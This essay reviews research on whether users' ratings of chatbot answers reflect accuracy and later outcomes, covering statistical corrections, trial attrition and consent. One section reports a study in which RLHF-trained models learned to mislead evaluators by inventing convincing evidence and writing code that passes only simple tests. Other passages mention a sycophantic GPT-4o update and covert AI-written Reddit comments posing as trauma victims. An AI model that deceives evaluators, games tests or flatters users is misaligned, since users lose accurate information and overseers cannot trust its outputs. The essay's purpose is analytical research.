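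The 79% probably overstates how often users keep quiet when they have a chance to object. Most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user said nothing after seeing the answer. In longer conversations the share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions. Failures were much rarer, and the annotators still classed most of them as invisible, but no user saw these answers, so nobody could have complained.

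Users sometimes object to correct answers. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 19% pushed back against a challenge that a language model classified as correct, while 12% pushed back when the assistant endorsed a belief that the model classified as incorrect. A developer who treated every objection as evidence of an error would partly be measuring how much people dislike disagreement.

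Those figures are rough. Huang didn't plan the split by correctness in advance, and when a second model judged the challenges, the gap was wider, with 27% of users objecting to incorrect challenges and 14% to correct ones. On a separate set of conversations, the judge used to identify pushback caught only about 45% of disagreements. The study also covers only the user's next message, so it doesn't capture what people find out later.

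A limited search found no public study of a deployed chatbot that links users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to later corrections. Some companies have both the ratings and the conversations, so they may have made this comparison privately.

### Medical answers judged by patients' standards and by doctors'

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared laypeople's opinions of medical answers with physicians'. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them as well. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, placing 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with answers from the AI or from doctors, without knowing who had written which.

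| Average judgement | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants' judgements of validity were only weakly related to accuracy. If people judged all 150 AI answers in the same way, about 42% of the answers they called valid would be low-accuracy, compared with 67% of those they called invalid. This gap is uncertain because Shekar and colleagues report significant differences in these ratings only between the high-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers.

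"Low accuracy" is also a broader category than "false". An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes", so the category could include answers that no physician had called wrong. The physicians who set the labels also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have lowered their ratings. In another experiment, physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI's answers about as accurate as the doctors', while those who knew it rated the AI's lower. Some of the answers that people supposedly overtrusted may therefore have been more accurate than their labels indicated.

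The participants only imagined being the patient, and nobody followed any advice, so the study can't show whether misplaced trust led to harm. They also found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI's, which may be why they trusted the AI more.

### Citations and votes

A user who can't judge a claim might look at whether it has a source. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025 on a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. The paper adds features such as length and number of citations to the formula for choices between two answers. A positive coefficient means that the answer with more of the feature tends to win. The coefficients for length (0.33) and number of citations (0.21) were both positive.

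For about 800 conversations, a language model then compared each cited claim with the web page behind it. Voters evidently rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. In either case, one extra unit on the researchers' standardised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

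This result is good evidence that votes are a weak check on sourcing, but it doesn't directly test truth, because a true claim can have an irrelevant citation and a web page can support a false claim. It is also a correlation, so answers with many citations may have won for other reasons, such as covering more of the question. Only about 19% of the questions asked for a simple fact. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the winning answer as the correct one, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 votes on a French comparison site, also distinguishes preference from factual accuracy.

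Voters may be better at noticing when an answer is out of date. Answers that cited Wikipedia lost slightly more often than others. In one case, a user who asked for sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information, apparently because the user noticed that the other answer's source was out of date.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how training a model on human feedback affects people's judgement of its output. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, the model wrote short programs, and students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. Both tasks already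 had correct answers, so the researchers could compare the evaluators' approval with the model's accuracy before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model built from general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
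| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the reward model built for the task, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers about stories, worse than chance. They earned twice as much for a correct judgement and used their full three minutes, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. The trained model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. In programming, it learned to write code that passed the few simple tests people tended to try.

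In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued that errors in the training set-up had produced much of this. The code cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model saw none of the story at all. The model could therefore still learn to give convincing answers, but had little chance of learning to give correct ones. The original study's first author told them that the reward model's limited information followed earlier research with human judges.

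Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

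Wen and colleagues' finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training remains valid for the models they tested, because the human evaluators could see the stories even though the reward model could not. But the study is now poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that it can happen, and note that optimising for users' feedback has caused it in real products. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong in their version had become more convincing. If they had, approval would have become a worse guide to truth even though the model became more accurate.

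### Checking answers whatever the rating

A developer with a limited budget might check only the answers that users disliked. In the invented example, the developer would read 210 answers, 180 of them true, and find 30 of the 100 errors. In an experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much more likely to disagree with a correct answer.

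Checking a random sample avoids this problem, because users' suspicions no longer determine which errors are found. The sample should include answers that nobody rated. If the developer also wants to compare approved answers with the rest, drawing equal numbers from each group is more efficient. If the true error rates were 8.9% and 14.3%, the developer would need to check about 540 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The developer must then weight each group's error rate by its share of all answers to get the overall rate.

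The developer can also use the sample to adjust the error rates recorded from users' corrections. For each group, the developer estimates the discovery rate by counting how many of the errors the checkers find had already been reported by users. Dividing the recorded error rates by these discovery rates (0.9% by 0.10 and 5.7% by 0.40) gives the true error rates, apart from rounding. This works only while the discovery rates stay the same, so the developer would have to repeat the check from time to time.

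In a small service, experts can check nearly everything. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) studied CataractBot in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*. The bot answers questions from cataract patients and their companions at an eye hospital in Bangalore. It replies within seconds and marks the answer as unverified. A doctor or coordinator then judges whether the answer is "accurate and complete", and the patient receives a correction if it isn't. Over 24 weeks, seven experts verified about 92% of the responses. If patients also rated every answer before the expert's verdict arrived, the hospital could compare the ratings with the verdicts without relying on patients to discover errors.

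Even this record would need careful reading. Experts corrected about 15% of the medical answers, but roughly three-quarters of all their corrections added information, and the researchers found invented content in only five cases, so most of the corrected answers were probably incomplete rather than false. Experts often overlooked questions about a particular patient's case, so the 8% of answers left unchecked were not a random sample. Doctors sometimes gave conflicting advice, so a patient's approval of an answer could match one doctor's advice and contradict another's.

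Another approach helps users find errors themselves. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension in which a second language model, by default from a different company, checks each reply and flags possible fabrications, overconfidence and flattery. If it flagged errors equally often in answers users liked and disliked, it could narrow the gap between how often users discover errors in each. In a two-week study of 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but this didn't necessarily lead to detectable changes in their behaviour. The second model can also be wrong, so its flags can't replace checking answers against a reference.

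A developer could also tell users what the check found and ask them to rate the answer again. Warren and colleagues did something similar in an experiment with 5,151 people, who judged an AI answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine before and after learning whether it was correct. Adding a confidence label or information about sources slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they knew whether the answer was correct. A developer who compared these ways of presenting answers only on first impressions could therefore choose one whose advantage doesn't last.

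## Missing ratings, lost participants and the measurement of outcomes

Researchers can check some facts themselves, such as a museum's opening hours, but they usually have to ask the user about outcomes such as whether a friendship recovered. Most users never rate an answer, let alone reply to a survey a month later.

### How few people are left

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use at work. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. Ratings can be much more common elsewhere. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of a public chatbot's users rated something, and that 19% of conversations contained a rating. Those conversations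 were about 23 messages long, which gave users many chances to rate, but they rated only about 5% of the chatbot's messages.

At the Google rate, a million conversations would include 20,000 with a rating. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of those users answered a survey after a week and half of them answered another after three months. That would leave 500 people. The sample also shrank in OpenAI's pop-up survey of ChatGPT users. Phang and colleagues don't report how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate is unknown. They could match only about 400 of the 4,076 respondents with affective cues, partly because they analysed control users only in aggregate and excluded people who held a fifth or more of their conversations in languages other than English.

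People decide for themselves whether to rate and reply, and their reasons may be related to how things went. A sample of five hundred may therefore be less accurate than a random sample of that size, which would estimate a percentage to within about 4 points. It isn't clear whether self-selection makes the ratings too positive or too negative, because we don't know what the silent users thought. Among users who did give feedback, the balance varied. About 80% of the rated Claude conversations had a thumbs-up, while likes and dislikes were almost equally common on the public chatbot. Google's developers expressed displeasure in about 7% of their messages and pleasure in about 1%.

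### Reweighting the ratings

Whether a researcher can correct for missing ratings depends on why they are missing. Let R be 1 if the user rated the conversation, let Y be whether the user was satisfied, and let X be something the developer knows about every conversation, such as its topic. Ratings are missing completely at random if every conversation has the same chance of getting one. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on X:

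P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X).

If satisfied and dissatisfied users differ in how often they rate even within a topic, the ratings are missing not at random.

When ratings are missing at random, inverse-probability weighting removes the bias. Each rating counts in proportion to 1 / P(R = 1 | X), where P(R = 1 | X) is the probability that a conversation with observed characteristics X gets rated, so it also represents similar conversations that nobody rated. Suppose X is the topic, and people rate relationship advice ten times as often as coding help. Each rating of coding help then counts ten times as much as a rating of relationship advice.

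| | Coding | Relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Rated | 80 (1%) | 200 (10%) |
| Thumbs-up | 60 (75%) | 100 (50%) |

The raw approval rate is 160 out of 280, or 57%. With weights of 100 for coding and 10 for relationships, it becomes 7,000 out of 10,000, or 70%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) uses the same principle, weighting each topic's approval rate by the topic's share of all conversations. It assumes that dissatisfied users are over-represented among raters overall, but that within a topic the decision to rate does not depend on satisfaction.

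That second assumption may well be false. Suppose that 90% of the coding users were satisfied, and that the dissatisfied ones were three times as likely to rate. Then 75% of the coding ratings would still be thumbs-up and every number in the table would be the same, but 82% of users across both topics would be satisfied. The developer cannot tell from the ratings whether 70% or 82% is right. To find out, they would have to ask a random sample of users who hadn't rated.

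*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adds a language model's guess at how each person would have rated. The method allows the chance of a rating to depend on the rater and the content, whereas some earlier methods assumed that ratings were missing completely at random. But the recorded characteristics must still account for the difference between those who rated and those who didn't.

Users' messages can make up for some missing ratings. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each message that followed a reply, and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of interactions, 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one public collection. Both methods miss users who read one answer and leave, and a third of the Google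 conversations had only one user message. The sentiment labels matched human labels 75% of the time, and only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a positive or negative sentiment label.

Even the ratings that users do give are rough measures. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), crowdworkers who reviewed users' ratings of a public chatbot agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Some disagreement is natural because a crowdworker may dislike a joke that the user enjoyed. But some of it probably comes from careless clicks, which weaken any link between ratings and later results.

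### Worst-case bounds for two trials

Researchers can use the same weighting to correct for people who miss a follow-up survey. If a quarter of lonely men over 60 return, each man who returns counts as four. This fails if the men who left were the ones who became lonelier during the study, and it can't correct for a group if nobody in it returns.

Worst-case bounds need no assumption about why people left. If a share q of the participants remains and a share p of them had some outcome, the share among everyone who started lies between

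qp and qp + (1 − q).

The lower figure supposes that nobody who left had the outcome, and the upper figure that everybody did.

The OpenAI and MIT trial recruited 2,539 people and kept 981, or 39%. If 20% of those 981 had got worse (an invented figure), the share among all 2,539 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the people who left got worse, to 69%, if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, and a researcher can narrow the range by making an assumption about the people who left. If they were between half and twice as likely to get worse as those who stayed, the share would be between 14% and 32%.

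In the UK advice trial, 2,190 of 2,302 participants returned, about 95%, and 75.6% of those in the advice conditions said they had followed the advice. If the advice conditions also kept 95%, the share among everyone assigned to them is between 72% and 77%. For the hobby group, whose rate was 59.5%, the range is 57% to 61%. The 16-point gap between the groups would therefore become a gap of between 10 and 20 points. For the OpenAI and MIT trial, the same calculation gives a range too wide to be useful. If 20% of completers had got worse in each of two groups, the true difference could be anything from 61 points in one direction to 61 in the other.

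These bounds account only for people who didn't answer. If some participants said they had followed advice when they hadn't, the true share could be below 72%.

Luettgau and colleagues had expected to lose 5% to 10% of their participants, and the higher pay for the second session may have kept the loss at the low end of that range. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial received $100 for completing the full study, but it took far more of their time.

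### Who completed the OpenAI and MIT trial

Some of the 1,558 missing people were excluded rather than choosing to leave. Fang and colleagues excluded participants who missed the daily task three days in a row within a week, averaged fewer than 10 messages a session, or did minimal chatting before filling in the daily survey. They also excluded those who took longer than 72 hours to complete one of the main surveys, or who didn't keep to their assigned mode of text or voice. Phang and colleagues describe the same 981 people but give looser criteria, which they call general guidelines. Participants needed at least 10 conversations in the assigned mode over the whole study, and could miss up to three days in a row, although Fang and colleagues say that missing three was enough to be excluded.

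The bigger problem is that the researchers applied these rules to people's behavior after random assignment, when the assigned chatbot could affect it. The text accounts had voice switched off, but people in the voice groups could still type, so mainly the voice groups risked breaking the rule about keeping to the assigned mode. The rule about messages may have excluded more people from the text group because, as Fang and colleagues point out, people who type may put several questions into one message. The trial could have lost different kinds of people from each group, such as impatient talkers from the voice groups and concise typists from the text group.

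Fang and colleagues say they distributed participants evenly over the nine conditions, which means about 282 in each. The final groups averaged 109 people and the smallest had 99, so the conditions kept 39% of their participants on average, and none kept less than 35%. It is mildly reassuring that no condition lost far more people than the average. But groups of similar size could still differ in loneliness for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's effect, for example if the engaging voice drove away participants who disliked being flattered and typing drove away participants who were too lonely to bother.

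### When loss biases a comparison

Losing many participants doesn't always bias a comparison between randomised groups. If the same sorts of people drop out whichever chatbot they are assigned, the remaining groups are still alike, and the difference between them is a fair estimate of the effect on people who complete such studies. People who will chat and fill in a survey every day for $100 may be more conscientious, or have more free time, than most ChatGPT users. The comparison is biased when the assigned chatbot changes who drops out and those people would have had different outcomes from the people who stayed.

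Researchers commonly test whether the groups lost people at different rates. The UK trial passed this test, but passing is much weaker evidence when a trial loses most of its participants, because the test compares how many people left, not who they were.

If the rates do differ, researchers can calculate Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee. These assume that the assigned version affects answering in only one direction, so that anyone who would answer the follow-up after using assistant B would also answer it after using assistant A. Imagine 100 people assigned to each:

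| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the follow-up | 90 | 80 |
| Do well, among those who answer | 54 (60%) | 40 (50%) |

Ten of A's 90 respondents answered only because they had A, but nobody knows which ten. If all ten did well, removing them leaves 44 of 80 who did well, or 55%. If all ten did badly, removing them leaves 54 of 80, or 67.5%. Among people who would answer with either assistant, A is therefore 5 to 17.5 percentage points better. The worst-case bounds, which cover all 200 people, range from A being 6 points worse to 24 points better.

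Lee bounds can be wide relative to small effects. If the voice groups in the OpenAI and MIT trial had kept 10% more people than the text group, the method would remove about a tenth of the voice participants from one end of the loneliness scale. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, this would shift the voice groups' average by nearly 0.2 standard deviations. The benefit of voice reported in March 2025 was about 0.05. Adjusting for starting loneliness would narrow the bounds. However, the assumption behind them is doubtful here, because the exclusion rules could remove some people only from the voice groups and others mainly from the text group.

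### Loss that creates a link between ratings and results

Random assignment doesn't protect a study of whether approval predicts results, because nobody assigns approval. Suppose 400 people use an assistant, and those who approve of it do well exactly as often as those who don't. People who liked the assistant or have good news to report return for the follow-up, but most of the others stay away.

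| | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 of 100 return | 80 of 100 return |
| Did not approve | 80 of 100 return | 20 of 100 return |

Among those who return, half of the approving users did well, compared with 80% of the others. Approval therefore appears to predict worse results, although the two were unrelated among all users. Approval would instead appear to predict better results if, for example, disappointed users who had approved were too embarrassed to reply.

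Reweighting by approval alone doesn't help, because people who gave the same rating may return at different rates depending on how things turned out for them. The data are then missing not at random, and the researcher has to get answers from some of the people who didn't return.

The link between heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial may have a similar problem. The exclusion rules removed many of the lightest users, so the light users who remained used the chatbot little but regularly. Such people might be unusually well organised or sociable.

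### Self-report, behaviour and the wish to please

Even when participants answer, their answers have to measure the right thing. Researchers can learn about some outcomes, such as how lonely a person feels, only through self-report, but other outcomes, such as whether someone applied for a job, leave evidence that a researcher could check.

Participants in the UK trial used a five-point scale to say whether the advice they had followed made them feel better. Those who said they had followed the advice scored about one point higher than those who said they hadn't. The question makes little sense to someone who followed no advice, so part of this gap may exist only because non-followers had nothing to report. The gap was also almost identical in the hobby group (0.98) and the advice group (1.00).

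Specific questions make it harder for participants to report what they think the researchers want to hear. A researcher could ask the woman who wrote to her estranged friend what day she sent the message and what the reply was, and only later ask whether the chatbot had helped. Ideally, the interviewer wouldn't work for the chatbot's developer. If everyone consented, the researcher could also ask the friend.

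Records of behaviour also contain errors. For the OpenAI and MIT trial, Phang and colleagues estimated time spent from the gaps between messages. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the actual gap; otherwise they counted 15 seconds. A participant who took two minutes to read a reply and type a long question was therefore credited with only 15 seconds. When they checked the method on voice conversations, it tended to underestimate the true length, and they say it may miss more of the time in text conversations. This may partly explain why the text group averaged 4.4 minutes a day, below the five minutes requested. The daily survey let participants continue only after five minutes, although they could have spent some of that time doing something else. Some of the extra time recorded for the voice groups may also be an artefact of the method.

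### Scales that start late or hardly move

Fang and colleagues measured starting levels of dependence and problematic use after a week of chatbot use, because it would be odd to ask people how much they would miss a chatbot they had never used. The baseline therefore includes any effect the chatbot had on these scores during that week.

Suppose the engaging voice raised dependence by 0.2 points in the first week and the gap then stayed the same. In the March analysis, a one-point difference in starting dependence was associated with a 0.76-point difference at the end. Adjusting for first-week scores would therefore remove about 0.15 of the 0.2 points, leaving an estimated effect of 0.05. The trial estimates the chatbot's effect on dependence after the first week, so it could miss most of the total effect if attachment forms quickly. Comparing the groups' final scores without this adjustment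 would avoid the problem, but the estimate would be somewhat less precise.

The socialising scale has a different weakness. Two of its six questions are about how many relatives and friends the participant has seen or heard from since last week. The other four are about how many the participant feels at ease with or could call on for help. Someone who stopped meeting friends and relatives for a month to talk to ChatGPT might give lower answers to only the first two, so the scale could understate the change.

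Statistically significant effects on these scales can also be too small to notice. The loneliness score is the average of eight answers, each from 1 to 4. Changing one answer from "sometimes" to "often" raises the score by 0.125. A difference of 0.03 between groups could mean that one person in four changed one answer by one step. It could also mean that three people in 100 became lonelier by a full point and nobody else changed, which would be much more worrying. We can't tell these cases apart from the averages, so a study should also report how many people changed by an amount that matters.

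The UK trial did this for depression and anxiety. Luettgau and colleagues counted people who crossed the clinical threshold of 3 on a two-question scale, and separately counted those whose score rose by at least 2. The second count is more informative about harm, because a one-point rise from 2 to 3 is enough to cross the threshold.

Fang and colleagues standardised daily use in their March analysis, so the coefficient of 0.03 for loneliness is the difference associated with one standard deviation more use, probably a few minutes a day, rather than one extra minute. The coefficient for dependence has the same unit, so the rise in dependence it predicts for the engaging-voice group may be too small for the trial to detect. The trial's failure to find an effect of voice is therefore only weak evidence that longer use doesn't cause dependence.

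### Classifiers standing in for feelings

Affective cues are available for every conversation, so survey non-response doesn't affect them. But they measure what people write, which may not reflect how they feel. One of the classifiers that Phang and colleagues used checks for "affectionate or appreciative" language, such as "Thank you for being here". A polite user could trigger it without feeling any attachment, and a lonely user who asks only about home repairs would trigger none of the classifiers.

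The bias towards false positives in long conversations can also be large. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and one flag marks the conversation, it will wrongly mark about 5% of conversations with five messages and about 39% of those with 50. Heavy users have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the chance that K messages drawn at random from the conversation would include a flagged one. For a conversation with N messages, m of them flagged, the score is

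1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. One flagged message out of 50 gives a score of 0.1 when K is 5, instead of 1. After this correction, the heaviest users still had more cues than light users, but the difference was smaller.

### Follow-up that comes too early or too late

A survey an hour after the conversation can measure a change in mood but not the friend's reply. The standard versions of the depression scale and one of the wellbeing scales in the UK trial cover the previous two weeks, so an answer given straight after a 20-minute conversation is almost entirely about the time before it. Any change in those answers probably reflects the person's mood while answering. The follow-up after two to three weeks suited these scales much better.

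Measuring too late can also miss a real benefit. Suppose a conversation improves wellbeing by 0.4 standard deviations after one week, and the benefit then halves every two weeks. After seven weeks it is 0.05. A trial with two equal groups needs roughly 16 / d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, so it would need 100 per group at one week and 6,400 at seven. A trial with 300 per group would probably find a benefit at one week and none at seven, and both results could be right. Harms may instead grow over time, and Phang and colleagues warn that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes in emotional wellbeing.

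### A study that would link ratings to outcomes

Researchers could recruit people who are about to ask a chatbot for help with a message to an estranged friend or relative. Before the session, they would ask each person about the quarrel, their mood and how often they are in touch with the friend or relative. They would then randomly assign each person to one of two versions of the assistant. Straight after the session, they would ask everyone for a rating, so the ratings wouldn't come only from people with strong feelings.

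After two weeks, the researchers would ask whether the user sent the message, what the reply was and whether the user and the recipient have spoken since. They would ask again after three months, because people can reconcile after a cold reply. They would analyze all participants in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, including those who used the assistant once and gave up, and would report how many participants were lost for each version and each rating.

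The number of people needed depends on how strong a link the study needs to detect. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between the sentiment of developers' messages in one four-week period and whether they used the assistant in the next. This figure gives a rough idea of what to expect, although returning to a coding tool isn't the same as benefiting from advice. Measurement error would lower the correlation. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't noise, and the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the rating had a reliability of 0.6 and the outcome 0.75, a true correlation of 0.15 would be observed as 0.10. If half of the users approved and half did well, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55% of the approving users did well, compared with 45% of the others.

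For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people with both a rating and an outcome must be about

n = ((1.960 + 0.842) / atanh(r))² + 3.

Here atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is almost equal to r when r is small. With r at 0.10, n is 783. If 80% of those asked give a rating and 70% of the raters answer the follow-up, the study has to start with about 1,400 people:

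| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Asked for a rating | 1,399 |
| Give a rating | 1,119 |
| Answer the follow-up | 783 |

If ratings were voluntary and users rated 2% of conversations, the researchers would need about 56,000 conversations, each with a different person, to get the same number of raters (1,119).

A sample of this size could show that approval predicts results overall. Prentice's condition is more demanding because it requires people who gave the same rating to do equally well with either version. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the versions in this comparison, the study would need about 1,570 complete records for each version, so it would have to start with about 5,600 people.

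Recruiting extra people makes up for lost precision but not for bias, so the researchers should also try again to reach some of those who don't answer. In the smaller study, 336 raters would miss the follow-up. The researchers could pick 100 of them at random, offer them more money and phone them. If 70 answered, each would count for 4.8 people in the analysis, and the share of raters about whom nothing is known would fall from 30% to about 9%. The worst-case range for the proportion who did well would shrink by the same amount, though phoning only 100 people would add sampling error.

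## Consent and privacy when ratings are linked to people's lives

Researchers can phone people who miss a follow-up survey only if they have kept a phone number. A developer can count thumbs-up ratings without knowing who gave them, but to link the woman's rating to her friend's reply, someone has to keep her identifying code or address for weeks, then ask her about a quarrel she may prefer to forget. The friend appears in the data too, and probably nobody has asked her permission. Other studies need facts about people's health, work or loneliness.

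Linking two records can also expose things that neither shows alone. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched people's ChatGPT histories with their records on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to find out how often participants had ChatGPT help with their answers. Of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, 68% had done so at least once, though it affected only 1% of their submissions. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, many of whom used ChatGPT less often, 11% admitted it when asked directly.

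The 408 workers had donated their chats to an unrelated study months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, so they had little reason to expect the two to be compared. They had been paid for nearly all the assisted submissions, but a worker might still fear losing income if Prolific saw the chats matched to the submissions.

### Data-protection rules

Europe's main rules are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which UK law largely copies. Replacing names with codes does not by itself exempt a study, because data generally remain personal if the people holding them can reasonably trace them to an individual. Article 9 sets stricter conditions for using information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, all of which people discuss with chatbots. Explicit consent is the most direct way to meet those conditions, and Article 7 lets people withdraw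 it at any time. But the GDPR allows some research without consent if EU or national law provides for it and the researchers apply safeguards, such as collecting only the data they need.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Common Rule, which sets federal requirements for consent and ethics review, mainly applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers, but usually doesn't protect what someone tells a general-purpose chatbot. An American company that studies its own users with its own money may therefore need little more than a privacy policy that allows the research, although some states have stricter laws.

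### Arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI handled consent differently in its two 2025 studies. In the platform study, Phang and colleagues linked the pop-up survey to conversations without anyone reading the chats, and kept only the labels that classifiers assigned. They say this followed the company's policy on user data. In the trial with MIT, the researchers obtained approval from an ethics board and explicit consent from each participant. They also gave participants new ChatGPT accounts, which kept earlier chats out of the study.

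Phang and colleagues say that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on emotional wellbeing, particularly one designed to detect psychological harm. A stricter rule for experiments is sensible because they change what happens to people, while the platform study only observed what people were already doing. But observation can also be intrusive. Someone who answers a pop-up about whether ChatGPT is a friend may not expect anyone to compare the answer with their conversations.

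The privacy measures on the platform also limited the findings. OpenAI had little information about its users, not even their gender. When someone's conversations became more emotional over time, Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or an event in the person's life had caused the change. Anthropic's privacy rules were stricter in one respect, limiting Sharma and colleagues to single conversations. This made it harder to trace a user's life from the data, and also harder to learn how things turned out for that user.

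In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) went further and matched about 130,000 ChatGPT users to data on their occupations, seniority and education that a vendor had assembled from public sources. The matching took place in a data clean room, a restricted computing environment that runs approved calculations on two organisations' records without letting either see the other's. Organisations commonly match people in such cases with a keyed hash, which turns each email address into a code that nobody can reproduce without the key. Each side computes the codes, and the software matches those instead of the addresses.

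Before running an analysis, the researchers needed approval from a committee of six co-authors and then from the data partner. The clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. If 99 users were anaesthesiologists, the researchers would see them only as part of a broader group, such as medical professionals, or not at all. On OpenAI's side, software removed personal details from the messages before classifiers sorted them, and none of the researchers read the messages. Harvard's ethics board approved the study, and the vendor deleted its data afterwards.

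Approving each query matters because totals can reveal information about individuals. Suppose one query covers all 150 nurses in the data and another covers the 149 who are under 65. Both groups are large enough to report, but subtracting one total from the other gives the figure for the one nurse who is 65 or older.

Chatterji and colleagues left out users under 18 and those who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Not opting out is much weaker than consent, since a user who lets OpenAI train on her messages has not agreed to let it look up her job.

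A clean room could also link ratings to later outcomes, such as a change in income, but the minimum group size would hide rare harms. If 100 users out of 10,000 came to serious harm after following advice, and 60 of them had given it a thumbs-up, the researchers could see the total of 100 but not how many had approved of the advice. A larger study would help, but a harm that affects one user in 2,000 would still involve only about 65 of the 130,000 users in the employment data.

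### Experiments on people who had not agreed

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week by hiding some of their friends' positive or negative posts. A 2014 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. Two of the three researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, which had decided that its ethics board did not need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

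The paper caused a public outcry, and the journal published an expression of concern that participants had not given informed consent or had a chance to opt out. The experiment was also poor at detecting harm. The researchers counted words in posts, which are only a rough sign of mood, and did not ask anyone how they felt. Someone who became depressed and stopped posting would have contributed no words to the count.

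The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has defended this sort of experiment. She argues that it is inconsistent to accept that companies constantly change their products for everybody without knowing the effects, but object when a company tries a change on a random few and measures what happens. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 partly supports her, since better testing might have spared users outside the test. But if a flattering chatbot counts as an experiment on emotional wellbeing, then by OpenAI's own principle the A/B test of the update should perhaps have included only users who opted in. Meyer's argument is a good reason to run tests, but not to hide them from the people involved, especially when a test needs facts about their private lives.

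Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more personal experiment without telling the people involved. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some users, the researchers first used a language model to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. They measured success by the "deltas" that members award to comments that change their minds. A delta is close to in-the-moment approval, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether the new opinions lasted.

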